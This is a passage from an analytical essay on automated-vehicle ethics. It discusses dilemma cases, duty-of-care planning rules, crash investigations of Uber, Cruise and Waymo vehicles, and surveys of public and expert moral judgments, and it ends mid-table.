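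Roff reaches a similar conclusion from the mathematics of driving software. She expects most automated cars to use a partially observed Markov decision process, a standard model for acting repeatedly with incomplete information. The car never knows the full state of its surroundings, for instance whether somebody is behind the van. It holds a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and updates it as new sensor data arrive. A policy tells it which action to take for each belief. The software looks for the policy with the highest expected value:

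$$V(b) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \ge 0} \delta^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here *b* is the car's current belief, $s_t$ is the state of the world at step *t*, $a_t$ is the action the car takes at that step, and *r* is the reward for that action in that state. The factor δ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The designers shape the value function *V* when they choose the rewards.

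Suppose a car's software deducts 1 point for the time lost by slowing down past a van, and slowing down removes a one-in-a-million chance of hitting somebody. The car slows down only if the penalty for a collision is more than a million points. An engineer who sets the penalty at 500,000 has decided, without facing an explicit dilemma, how much danger pedestrians will face for the sake of quicker journeys. Roff thinks the public should examine choices like this one, along with wider effects, such as shops sending automated vehicles to well-off customers while poor districts without a supermarket get no service.

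She also doubts that a learning system could acquire the right response to trolley cases. Such systems learn from many repetitions, including failures. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, for example, let a drone crash 11,500 times to teach it to navigate. Nobody would train a car that way on people. Training in a simulation would not supply the moral answer either, because someone must first tell the software which outcome counts as right.

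Roff is right about that, but it weakens her case for ignoring forced choices, because the rewards that govern ordinary driving also govern emergencies. If the designers penalise every expected death equally, the car in the parked-van case will swerve towards the cyclist, whether or not anyone thought about cyclists when choosing the penalty. Studying such cases is one way to find out how a car will behave under a given set of rewards.

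Julian De Freitas and colleagues proposed in 2021 testing automated cars for common sense in ordinary traffic. A human learner can pass a short driving test because the examiner assumes that an adult already knows a lot, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road. Examiners can't assume this about software. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, wants something similar in the first federal performance standards for automated vehicles, which the US road safety regulator is now drafting. Manufacturers would have to show what a vehicle does when a police officer waves it through a red light, when an ambulance needs it to clear a junction, and when its own confidence drops. The regulator had warned in July 2026 of a pattern of driverless vehicles getting in the way of emergency crews, which supports the complaint that neglected everyday problems are the urgent ones. Such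 a test could also include the parked van. Examiners would check that the car slows down before it reaches the van, and what it does if somebody steps out too late for it to stop.

### A fixed duty of care

Critics of the dilemma debate still have to say what the car should do when prevention fails. The most developed proposal, from engineers at Ford and Chris Gerdes of Stanford University, is *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022). It treats driving as a social contract whose terms are the traffic code and the way courts interpret it. Under that contract, a car owes a duty of care to each road user separately, and it may not break its duty to one person to get a better result for another.

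To turn this into software, they define a margin around the car, the smallest distance to another road user that still counts as taking proper care. It varies with speed, road surface and the kind of road user. When the planner predicts a collision, it works through these steps:

1. It looks for a path that avoids the collision, obeys traffic law and keeps the margin from everybody, or at least from everybody except the person it is about to hit.
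2. If there is none, it considers paths that break traffic law. Such a path must avoid the collision, keep the margin from everybody else, and end with the car driving legally again or in a safe state.
3. If that fails too, it uses all the braking and steering it has to soften the collision, while still keeping the margin from everybody else.

In their example, a pedestrian suddenly enters a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the other lane is empty, the car crosses the line and goes around the pedestrian. If another vehicle is coming, the car stays in its lane and brakes as hard as it can. It would also stay in its lane and brake in the parked-van case, because swerving either way would put someone else at risk.

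In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes argues that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it, without involving anyone else, since people who follow the rules are entitled to expect a safe journey. Lawlor (2022), in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, defends nearly the same policy, that a car should swerve only if this imposes no risks on others. He thinks this follows from how moral and legal responsibilities are distributed, even for someone who would divert the trolley in the trolley problem. Smith, in *Slow down that runaway ethical trolley*, suggests a looser version that gives weights to general rules such as slowing down, avoiding people and staying in lane. He accepts that such rules will sometimes fail, in return for getting the larger benefits of automation sooner.

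A fixed duty is useful because it works without predicting injuries or guessing anyone's age, and because it answers the question that many companies avoid. But D'Amato and colleagues go too far when they present it as needing no "endless philosophical debate", because several moral choices are built into it.

One design decision is to count collisions without regard to severity. The planner will not cause one collision to avoid another. Even if the parked car were empty, the vehicle would apparently hit the pedestrian at 36 km/h rather than scrape the car's side. A ranking of duties that put people above property would avoid this result.

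Engineers must also choose the width of the margin. Suppose the car could miss the pedestrian by passing 1.2 m from the cyclist. It may do so if the margin for cyclists is 1 m, but must stay in lane if the margin is 1.5 m. D'Amato and colleagues recognise that an overcautious margin can rule out useful evasive action. They face the same difficulty with speed. American model traffic law forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" given "actual and potential hazards", and a person hidden by a van is surely a potential hazard. Engineers still have to turn that phrase into a number, which again requires them to compare lives with hours.

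The duty also doesn't settle what the car should do when several people are already in danger. If two pedestrians step out from opposite sides, both are part of the original conflict, and the steps don't determine which one the car should steer away from. Gerdes also lists mechanical failures, fallen trees and sinkholes among the causes of collisions. No road user created those conflicts, so the argument that a conflict should stay with whoever created it does not apply.

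### Replies in defence of the question

Keeling calls the claim that such cases will not arise the "Not Going to Happen Argument". One reply is that even very rare cases add up. Freewheeling's *Why Doesn't the AV Industry Care About the "Trolley Problem"?* cites an estimate that people drive 12 trillion miles a year worldwide. If a trolley case arose only once in 12 billion miles, there would still be about 1,000 a year. The rate is a guess, but the reasoning shows that being very rare is not enough to make such cases not worth a policy.

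The argument about priorities still stands. If all 1,000 cases resembled the parked-van case, the difference between braking and swerving left would be about 40 deaths a year worldwide, compared with about 40,200 road deaths in the United States alone in 2016. A company with a hundred safety engineers should have nearly all of them work on making its cars detect hazards better, slow down earlier and brake harder, but it can still ask a few to decide what the car does when those measures fail.

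Gerdes says that a car whose makers never considered dilemmas "would nevertheless behave in some way" when it faced one, either by design or as a by-product of its other rules. Patrick Lin adds that designers bear more responsibility for a bad outcome because they have time to get the decision right. A manufacturer that chooses to brake in lane may well be right, but it needs to defend that choice against the alternatives, which requires the kind of argument that critics of these dilemmas wanted to avoid.

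The remaining reply defends the use of unrealistic cases as a method. Keeling compares trolley cases to the ideal gas law in physics, which describes gases whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, yet the law shows how pressure depends on temperature. Similarly, a case whose options differ only in the number of victims can show whether numbers matter, even if it never happens. Lin says that these cases isolate and stress-test assumptions, much as a laboratory experiment varies one cause and holds everything else constant.

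This is a fair defence of using unrealistic cases, but it has limits. Physicists know how to correct the gas law for real gases, but there is no agreed way to adjust a trolley verdict for probability and fault. A case in which everyone at risk is certain to die cannot show how to compare one person's risk of 0.06 with risks of 0.04 and 0.03 to two others. The intuitions these cases draw on are also doubtful. Joshua Greene found that most people would use a switch to drop a man through a trapdoor onto the track, although most think it wrong to push him, and it is hard to see why that difference should matter morally. Idealised cases seem most useful for showing what a principle implies, and less reliable for deciding what cars should do.

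Goodall agrees with the critics that trolley cases assume too much certainty and offer too few options, but he thinks the ethical question remains. He treats it as risk management, which covers ordinary driving as well as crashes. On this view, the same weighting of risks should govern lane position, speed past a parked van and the last second before a crash. A designer can then use rare forced choices to check the weights and common driving situations to find out how much the weights matter.

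## Whether forced choices occur in operation

The claim that good design removes dilemmas is partly a factual one, and crash investigations can test it. An event is a real forced choice only if three things are true:

- Every action the machine could physically take would have broken a norm against endangering people.
- The machine had detected the alternatives, including the people each one would endanger.
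- It had time to choose between them.

The parked-van case was designed to meet these conditions. Real events are harder to judge, partly because whether they meet the conditions can change from moment to moment. A car with several harmless options two seconds before a crash may have none a quarter of a second before it. A car that hits somebody when the next lane was free has made an error rather than a moral choice, and a car that brakes without ever detecting the cyclist beside it has not chosen to spare her.

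### The death in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 70 km/h while an employee in the driver's seat supervised. The timeline comes from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

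| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Continued |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately an unknown object and a vehicle | Continued |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, not in the car's path | Continued |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her to the right |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Found the steering plan no longer possible and suppressed braking |
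| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

The car hit her at 63 km/h. The software discarded its record of her movement each time it reclassified her, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, most of them standing still or travelling along the next lane. Its plan to steer right also treated her as stationary, and it failed because she kept walking in that direction.

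Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision needed braking harder than 7 m/s² or a very abrupt change in braking. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard, looked for another path and gave the operator time to take over, but it did not alert the operator when that second began. After the delay, the car braked if the permitted braking could still prevent the crash. Otherwise it only slowed gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. Uber said it added the delay because false alarms might cause needless violent manoeuvres.

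The Tempe crash did not involve a forced choice. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking within 3.5 s of the car first detecting the woman. The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash, and her phone was streaming a television show. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor.

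Even 1.2 s before impact, braking was clearly the right response. The car had about 22 m left, and police found that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road. With the 0.3 s delay assumed in the parked-van case, full braking would have cut the impact speed to roughly 31 km/h. Nothing in the timeline suggests that braking would have endangered anyone else on the road.

Uber's engineers had made the moral choice earlier, when they weighed false alarms against missed hazards. Their concern about false alarms was reasonable, since a car that brakes hard for nothing can be hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving test cars, another vehicle rear-ended the Uber car, although the NTSB does not link these collisions to false alarms.

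But the two dangers were easier to reconcile than Uber's design implied. Uber had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed perfect sensors. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber removed the one-second delay after the crash and reported no increase in false alarms in tests at up to 40 km/h. These results support the critics who want engineers to concentrate on detection and braking.

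### The Cruise collision in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her about 6 m. The taxi had no passengers. Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a partly redacted analysis of the technical causes by the engineering firm Exponent. Koopman (2024) used both to build an independent timeline in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*.

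The pedestrian had started crossing against the signal and was standing in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed about 6.5 m in front of the car, 0.78 s before it reached her. The car was travelling at 30 km/h and did not command braking or steering until 0.25 s before impact, so it had hardly slowed when it hit her.

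Koopman concludes that the car could have avoided hitting the pedestrian if it had responded immediately. Exponent thinks the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Exponent calculated that the car would have had to start braking at least 0.78 s before impact, but she landed at that moment, which left no time for the software to detect her. To be sure of missing her, the car would have had to react to the Nissan hitting her, about two seconds earlier. Its software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with the car's own path.

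The car could therefore have slowed down harmlessly when somebody was about to be hit in the next lane. It may have had no harmless option in the last 0.4 s, after its software predicted a collision. It steered slightly to the right, where flexible posts separated its lane from a cycle lane. If a cyclist had been riding there, the situation would have been close to the parked-van case. But the software was no longer tracking the pedestrian reliably and was reacting to an unidentified object in the road, so it could not have compared her risk with a cyclist's.

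The dragging was much easier to avoid. The car stopped with the pedestrian underneath it, then moved off about a twentieth of a second later. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after a side impact. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map kept it from detecting this. It reached 12 km/h before it detected unusual wheel movement and began to stop. Remote staff connected after the manoeuvre had begun.

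Pulling over is a common fallback manoeuvre because a car standing in traffic obstructs other people and can cause another crash. The duty to keep the road clear therefore conflicted with the duty not to move a car that had just hit somebody, but the second duty plainly outweighs the first. Exponent says that an attentive human driver would not have driven on without investigating. The car could have stayed still, so this was not a forced choice either.

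Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023. In its summary of the case, NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, quotes Cruise's explanation that a car might "attempt to pull over out of traffic instead of remaining stationary" after hitting a person low on the ground. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, which contains Cruise's own description of the defect, acknowledges that the manoeuvre could increase the risk of injury. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024) argues that simpler precautions, such as waiting for remote confirmation before moving or keeping a safety driver in the car, would have prevented the dragging.

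The proposal to let a machine fall back on a simple action when it cannot resolve a dilemma still requires someone to make sure that the machine detects when that action would do harm. A default that is safe in most crashes can be very dangerous in one that the software misunderstands.

### The child in Santa Monica

Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026 resembles the parked-van case more closely. The child ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle near a primary school during drop-off. By Waymo's account, its driverless car braked from about 27 km/h to less than 10 km/h before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. Waymo also estimated, using a model, that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 23 km/h. NHTSA opened an investigation.

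The car apparently could not stop in time once the child was in the road. Other children were nearby, so swerving might have put one of them in danger, and every option may have endangered somebody. But Waymo does not explain in its account whether the car evaluated swerving or what it had detected on either side, so the car may have compared the risks to several people or simply braked.

The car's low speed probably mattered more than any such comparison. With the braking and reaction time assumed in the parked-van case, slowing from 27 to 10 km/h takes about 5.3 m. A car going 50 km/h would have hit the child at about 48 km/h after the same distance. But near a school at drop-off time, it is foreseeable that a child could be behind a double-parked vehicle, so even 27 km/h may have been too fast.

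None of the accounts of these three events describes a car turning away from one person and towards another. The closest event in the NTSB's report happened during Uber's testing, when an oncoming vehicle entered the lane of one of its cars. The human operator took control, steered away and hit a parked car. The NTSB does not mention anybody in the parked car, but if somebody had been inside, the manoeuvre would have been much like the right-hand swerve in the parked-van case.

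### Conflicts between traffic law and safety

It is much easier to find cases where a traffic rule conflicts with safety or with other people's needs. A car behind a broken-down lorry may have to cross a solid line or wait indefinitely. A car may also need to move past a red light to let an ambulance through. In Ross's terms, the traffic rule is usually the weaker duty if the way is clear. The hard part for software is recognising that an exception applies and acting in time.

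One of Uber's test cars hit a bent post leaning into its lane from a cycle lane. The NTSB does not explain why the car did not go around it. A human driver would probably have moved over, even if this meant crossing a lane marking.

Emergencies have caused more serious trouble. Koopman reports that Cruise's relations with San Francisco's authorities were already tense before the October collision, especially because its cars got in the way of emergency crews. After one of them collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger, California's vehicle regulator asked Cruise to scale back its operations. NHTSA issued a warning about driverless vehicles and emergency crews in July 2026, which suggests that the problem continued after Cruise's service ended.

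Failed traffic lights can affect a whole fleet at once. In December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put out signals across a third of the city. According to *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026), Waymo's cars treated dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing. The requests arrived faster than the staff could answer them, and groups of cars stood at dark junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

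Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that night without a crash or an injury. Slotkin thinks the public reacted to the stopped cars and overlooked this safety record. That is partly fair, but stopped cars can also cause harm. One car that stops to ask for help causes little trouble, but dozens stopping at once can block fire engines, which are needed more during a blackout. If fifteen requests arrive each minute and staff can answer only ten, 300 cars will be waiting after an hour. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

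A similar problem can arise without any conflict of rules. The Telegraph India reports that more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stalled simultaneously in Wuhan, stranding passengers and blocking traffic, and that China responded by suspending new licences for autonomous vehicles. Stopping is a reasonable default for one vehicle, but designers also have to consider what happens when every vehicle in a city stops at once.

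Some breaches of traffic law involve no conflict between law and safety. Before the San Francisco collision, both favoured slowing down, but the Cruise car sped up from about 9 to 22 km/h while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because it predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman argues that the car may have broken a California rule requiring drivers to take care and slow down for people in a crossing.

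### Crash rates and the frequency of forced choices

Crash rates per distance driven show how much danger remains. Waymo reports that its vehicles, over more than 220 million miles, had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers on the same roads, 93% fewer pedestrian injuries and 84% fewer cyclist crashes. Slotkin, who cited these figures in July 2026, says that analyses in peer-reviewed journals have reached similar conclusions.

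Tsipursky cites a smaller reduction from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, which found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers. The two results are compatible because they measure different things. Police-reportable crashes include many minor ones, and probably many in which another driver hits a robotaxi that could do little to avoid it. Neither figure includes incidents in which a car blocks an ambulance, stands in a cycle lane or illegally passes a school bus.

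It is also hard to tell from the figures how a car distributes unavoidable harm. Suppose human drivers would injure 100 pedestrians and have 100 crashes with cyclists. With Waymo's reductions, there would be 7 pedestrian injuries and 16 cyclist crashes. Both groups would be far safer, but cyclists would account for a larger share of the remaining cases. That could be because the cars sometimes protect pedestrians at cyclists' expense, but it could equally be because crashes with cyclists are harder to avoid, such as when a cyclist hits the back of a stopped car.

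Estimating how often forced choices occur requires knowing how often collisions are unavoidable and in what share of those the car could have moved the harm to someone else. The Cruise collision was the company's first to injure a pedestrian in more than five million miles. If a similar injury happened once every five million miles, and the car could have moved the harm to someone else in one in twenty of those collisions, there would be one forced choice every 100 million miles, or about two in Waymo's 220 million miles. But one collision is a very weak basis for a rate, and the one in twenty is only a guess.

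A complete search of Waymo's records would help, but even if it found no forced choices, the true rate would remain uncertain. Under a standard statistical rule, if no event occurs in *n* miles, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate is about 3/*n* per mile. For 220 million miles, that is one event every 73 million miles. If automated cars drove the estimated 12 trillion miles that people drive worldwide each year, there could be about 160,000 forced choices a year at this upper limit. The earlier guess of one in 12 billion miles would give about 1,000, and 220 million miles without a case would be consistent with either rate. Ruling out a rate higher than one in 12 billion miles would take about 36 billion miles without a case.

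### What the data would need to show

Crash reports describe what a car did but rarely the paths it rejected. The Tempe investigation is unusually detailed because it identifies one abandoned plan, the steering path to the right, and when that path became impossible. But the published timeline omits the planner's score for that path and any other paths the planner compared. The public version of Exponent's analysis gives less detail because Cruise redacted much of it to protect confidential business information.

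Crash reports also miss forced choices that end without a crash, so a count based only on them would be too low. Suppose the car in the parked-van case swerves left to spare the pedestrian and has a 60% chance of hitting the cyclist. In four out of ten such encounters, it endangers the cyclist but misses her, and nobody files a crash report.

Sometimes it is unclear whether software was driving. In June 2026, a photograph of a Waymo car that had hit a motorcyclist in London convinced many people online that the technology was dangerous. O'Malley (2026) reports in *Autonomous cars do not have to turn Britain into an America-style…* that when he asked Waymo, the company told him an employee had been driving the car manually. Waymo's logs should be able to confirm this, but the public has only the company's statement.

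To establish whether a forced choice occurred, investigators would need the following for each moment before the crash:

- the paths the planner generated, with the reason it rejected each one
- the people and vehicles it had detected near those paths, and how confident it was about them
- its estimates of probability and injury, with the penalties it applied
- the time at which each path stopped being physically possible
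- whether software, a driver or remote staff controlled the car, and any instructions that remote staff sent

In the parked-van case, a log might show that the planner estimated a risk of 0.10 to the pedestrian and 0.06 to the cyclist, and that the car braked while it could still have swerved. That would be good evidence of a choice between them. If the log contained no cyclist, the car would have braked without detecting the cyclist, so there would have been no such choice.

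Investigators could not prove from the log alone that every option was harmful, because the planner may have failed to generate a safe path. They would need to reconstruct the scene and work out independently what the car could have done, as Exponent did for braking in San Francisco.

Software that learns to drive from examples may not produce a list of rejected paths. Investigators could instead run it again on the recorded scene with one person removed. If the car swerves left when the cyclist is absent and brakes when she is there, her presence changed its decision. After the Tempe crash, Uber ran a similar test by putting the recorded sensor data through newer software, and found that the car would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. Investigators can run this kind of test only if the company has kept the sensor data and lets them use the software.

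## What people judge the machine should do

A complete log could show that a car hit a cyclist to spare a pedestrian, but not whether it was right to do so. Many researchers have therefore asked people what the car should do, by surveying the public, putting volunteers in driving simulations and interviewing engineers. More recently, researchers have also questioned language models. Some answers are almost always the same, while others change or even reverse with the format of the question.

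### Approving of a car but not buying it

In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) reported six online surveys of Americans. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and paid them 25 cents each. Most participants thought a car should sacrifice its passenger to save a larger number of pedestrians, but they would rather buy a car that protected its passenger.

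The first survey asked 182 people about a car that must kill either its one passenger or ten pedestrians, and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. The second varied the number of pedestrians from one to 100. It found that 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, and approval rose with the number saved.

In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding in the car with somebody else, such as a family member. On average they still rated the sacrifice as moral. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them. A fourth survey asked 267 people to divide 100 points among several ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its own passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for other people to have,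 but only 33 as a car to buy for themselves.

The last two surveys were about regulation. Average support for a law requiring such sacrifices stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of considering an automated car was 59 out of 100 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and his colleagues conclude that, by delaying a safer technology, regulation could cause more deaths than it prevents.

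That conclusion depends heavily on the buying figures, which are weak evidence about sales. The participants had just imagined the car killing them, which few people do when shopping for a car, and nobody could yet buy such a car. The researchers warn that the gap reflects opinion at the start of a public debate and may not last.

For the parked-van case, the 23% is more relevant than the 76%, because only one pedestrian is in danger. But swerving right in that case would expose the passenger to a risk of 0.04 rather than certain death, and these surveys had no questions about risks.

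### The Moral Machine

The same three researchers later helped to build the Moral Machine, the website whose data Noothigattu and colleagues used for their voting system. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors from 233 countries and territories. Each decision was a choice between two groups, one of which the car would kill. The website varied nine factors:

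- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- young or elderly people
- women or men
- fit or less fit people
- people of higher or lower social status
- people crossing legally or illegally
- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

The researchers measured each factor by how much it changed a group's chance of being spared. For age, the calculation is

$$\text{effect of age} = P(\text{spared} \mid \text{young}) - P(\text{spared} \mid \text{elderly})$$

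The website mixed the other features at random, so their influence averages out. The effect of age was 0.49, which means that when one group was young and the other elderly, visitors spared the young in about three-quarters of cases (0.745 − 0.255 = 0.49).

Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status, though less strongly. The preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for keeping the car on course were so weak that Awad and colleagues doubt they matter for policy. Nearly half a million visitors also answered questions about themselves. Their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference, and none of these reversed a preference.

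Differences between countries were larger. The researchers grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by similarity of results and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some countries with French influence. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a stronger preference for women and fit people, and a weaker preference for humans over pets.

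Some of these differences correlate with countries' legal and economic conditions. People in countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally, and people in countries with more economic inequality treated rich and poor characters less equally. These correlations suggest the answers reflect real attitudes and are not just noise from a game. They also make the preferences harder to defend as guidance, because inequality in a country is a poor reason for its cars to favor rich people over poor people.

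Visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries' populations. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this and say policymakers should not treat the data as conclusive evidence of what societies want. They also acknowledge that every death in the scenarios was certain and that the car always identified everybody correctly.

### The option of treating people equally

The website also gave visitors no way to say that a feature should not count. In a reply published in 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people answer that the car should treat both groups equally. With that option, many more people wanted the car to ignore personal features than the Moral Machine's results suggest.

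A forced choice can make a minority's preference look like a general one. Suppose 80% of visitors think social status is irrelevant but, with no way to say so, pick at random, while the other 20% always spare the person of higher status. That person then survives in 60% of cases and the other in 40%, so the measured effect is 0.20 in favour of high status. The 0.49 effect for age is too large to dismiss completely on these grounds. Still, people who lean towards saving a child when they must choose may not want engineers to program that preference into every car.

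The wording may also encourage quick reactions. *Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles* describes a laboratory experiment that reused the Moral Machine's pictures and followed its instructions as closely as possible. The experimenters told participants to answer from gut instinct. That is a reasonable way to study intuitions, but a designer with months to decide should give more weight to what people think after reflection.

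### Steering in virtual reality

Someone at the wheel might not do what they recommend on a screen. *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (Faulhaber, Dittmer and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 189 people who drove a car in virtual reality. Figures appeared ahead in both lanes, and the driver had to choose a lane.

Nearly everybody saved the larger group. Only 7 of the 189 drivers drove at two adults instead of one. Seven drove at six instead of one, and 12 drove at four instead of one. Drivers also tended to hit older figures and spare younger ones. To check whether drivers were just avoiding small figures, the researchers had adults kneel, and drivers still spared the child.

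Another set of trials put a single adult on the pavement and a group in the road. The researchers expected drivers to protect the person on the pavement, who was uninvolved, but being on the pavement made little difference. Most drivers mounted it to save a larger group, most consistently when at least three people were in the road. This is hard to reconcile with the ranking of duties that puts uninvolved people first. But the parked-van case has only one pedestrian in the road, and people who would mount a pavement to save a group of three may not do so for a single pedestrian.

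Drivers could also save a group by steering off a cliff. About half did so even for very small groups, and the threshold that best described the drivers overall was five people saved. This is more self-sacrifice than Bonnefon's surveys would suggest, though the cliff was virtual and the drivers were in no real danger. Some participants said afterwards that the car was going too slowly to kill anyone, so they may have hit the group believing everyone would survive.

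It is unclear how much the realism itself matters. *Goodness behind a wheel* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, some of which found that immersive versions of trolley dilemmas made people more likely to choose the better total outcome. But a comparison of written, video and virtual-reality versions of road dilemmas found no significant difference between them. Having people drive a car instead of judging one is also different from changing the display, and a manufacturer deciding on a policy is not in a driver's position.

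### Risks instead of certain deaths

The experiments described so far told people, or at least implied, who would die. Björn Meder and colleagues (2019) instead asked participants about a car that could either brake in its lane or swerve, where either action might hit somebody. They report that answers changed considerably with the probabilities of a collision when participants knew them, and less when they did not. Many participants treated an emergency stop in lane as a reasonable default, even when swerving would have caused less expected harm. After a collision, participants' judgment of the car also depended less on how bad the outcome was if the car had stayed in its lane than if it had swerved.

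This result is compatible with the weak preference for staying on course in the Moral Machine, where the car had lost its brakes and staying on course meant driving into people without slowing down. In Meder's experiments, staying on course meant an emergency stop, which reduces the danger and is what other road users expect. People can therefore strongly prefer braking in lane even if they have little attachment to inaction as such.

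Sebastian Krügel and Matthias Uhl also asked about risks in their representative German survey, and people were willing to accept some danger themselves to benefit others. This suggests that the selfishness in Bonnefon's surveys depends partly on the stakes. Someone who refuses to buy a car that would certainly kill her may still accept one that drives 20 cm closer to a lorry to give a cyclist more room.

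### Interviews with experts

The people who build and regulate the cars have no settled answer either. Milford, Malgir and colleagues (2025) interviewed 46 experts for *All things equal*, 24 in a Swiss group and 22 in an international one. Of these, 33 had worked directly on automated vehicles, ten had more general experience in automation or traffic control, and three worked for regulators.

The interviewers described two situations. In one, a car comes round a blind bend and must hit one of two pedestrians about whom the expert knows nothing. In the other, a boulder falls into the road, and the car must either hit it, killing the car's occupant, or swerve onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian. The interviewers tested each answer by changing the details, for example by adding people or placing somebody on the wrong side of the road.

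Thirteen of the 46 experts kept their opinion in both situations, and eight changed it in both. Another eight changed it in only one, and eleven wavered without settling on a new view. The remaining six avoided the question. So 27 changed their minds or became unsure under fairly gentle pressure. A questionnaire that records only a first answer would have missed this.

Seventeen experts gave the number of lives as a reason for changing or keeping their view. Some made the practical argument that a car can predict one person's movements better than a group's, so it is safer to give the group more space. One rejected the argument from numbers, comparing it to killing a healthy person for their organs. Ten thought obeying the rules of the road mattered most. One expert, asked to imagine a school bus, first considered the developer's public relations and concluded, "This is not good either way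 for the company." Others considered who was responsible for the danger, or how a crash would affect the community as a whole.

These numbers describe only the interviews and are not a measure of opinion across the industry. The researchers chose participants first for their expertise and then through referrals, and asked each one different follow-up questions. Nearly all the participants worked in Western countries. The scenarios also excluded the answer some engineers most wanted to give. One said that the car should have more than two options and should distribute risk according to several principles.

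### Judgments about ordinary driving

Experts seem to agree more when the stakes are lower. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. They showed the specialists a video of an automated car stuck behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The passenger has an important meeting, solid double lines forbid crossing the centre of the road, and the opposite lane is empty for the moment.

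The experts named 13 kinds of reason that should guide the car. They consistently put safety first and were flexible about the traffic rule. They also considered comfort, efficiency and public acceptance, but differed in how they traded these off. The researchers used these findings to derive a framework in which a car may depart from the law, within limits, if following it strictly would undermine something more important.

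But putting safety first does not settle when the car should overtake. Crossing the line gives the cyclist more room but creates a small risk of meeting an oncoming vehicle. Waiting behind the cyclist may lead an impatient driver behind the car to try a more dangerous manoeuvre. The interviews show which considerations experts recognise, but not how much risk they would accept for a shorter journey.

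A research programme at North Carolina State University has tried to measure how such considerations combine. Its model has three parts: the driver's character and intentions, whether the driver follows the rules, and what happens as a result. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, the original plan was to show thousands of people seven traffic scenarios in virtual reality, each in eight versions. In one scenario, a caring or abusive parent driving a child to school reaches a yellow light. The parent either stops or speeds up, and the child either arrives on time or misses school because of a minor crash.

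The published experiments are smaller than that. In *Morality on the road* (Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues, 2025), 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy read two scenarios. In September 2026, Cecchini and colleagues reported results from 457 ethicists, about half of whom read slightly changed versions of the same two scenarios while the rest watched them on video. They also showed five scenarios to 146 students on a 360-degree screen. Everyone rated the driver's conduct from 1 to 10. The table shows how many points a good version of each part of a scenario added to the rating, compared with a bad version.

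| Participants and format | Good character | Keeping the rule | No collision |
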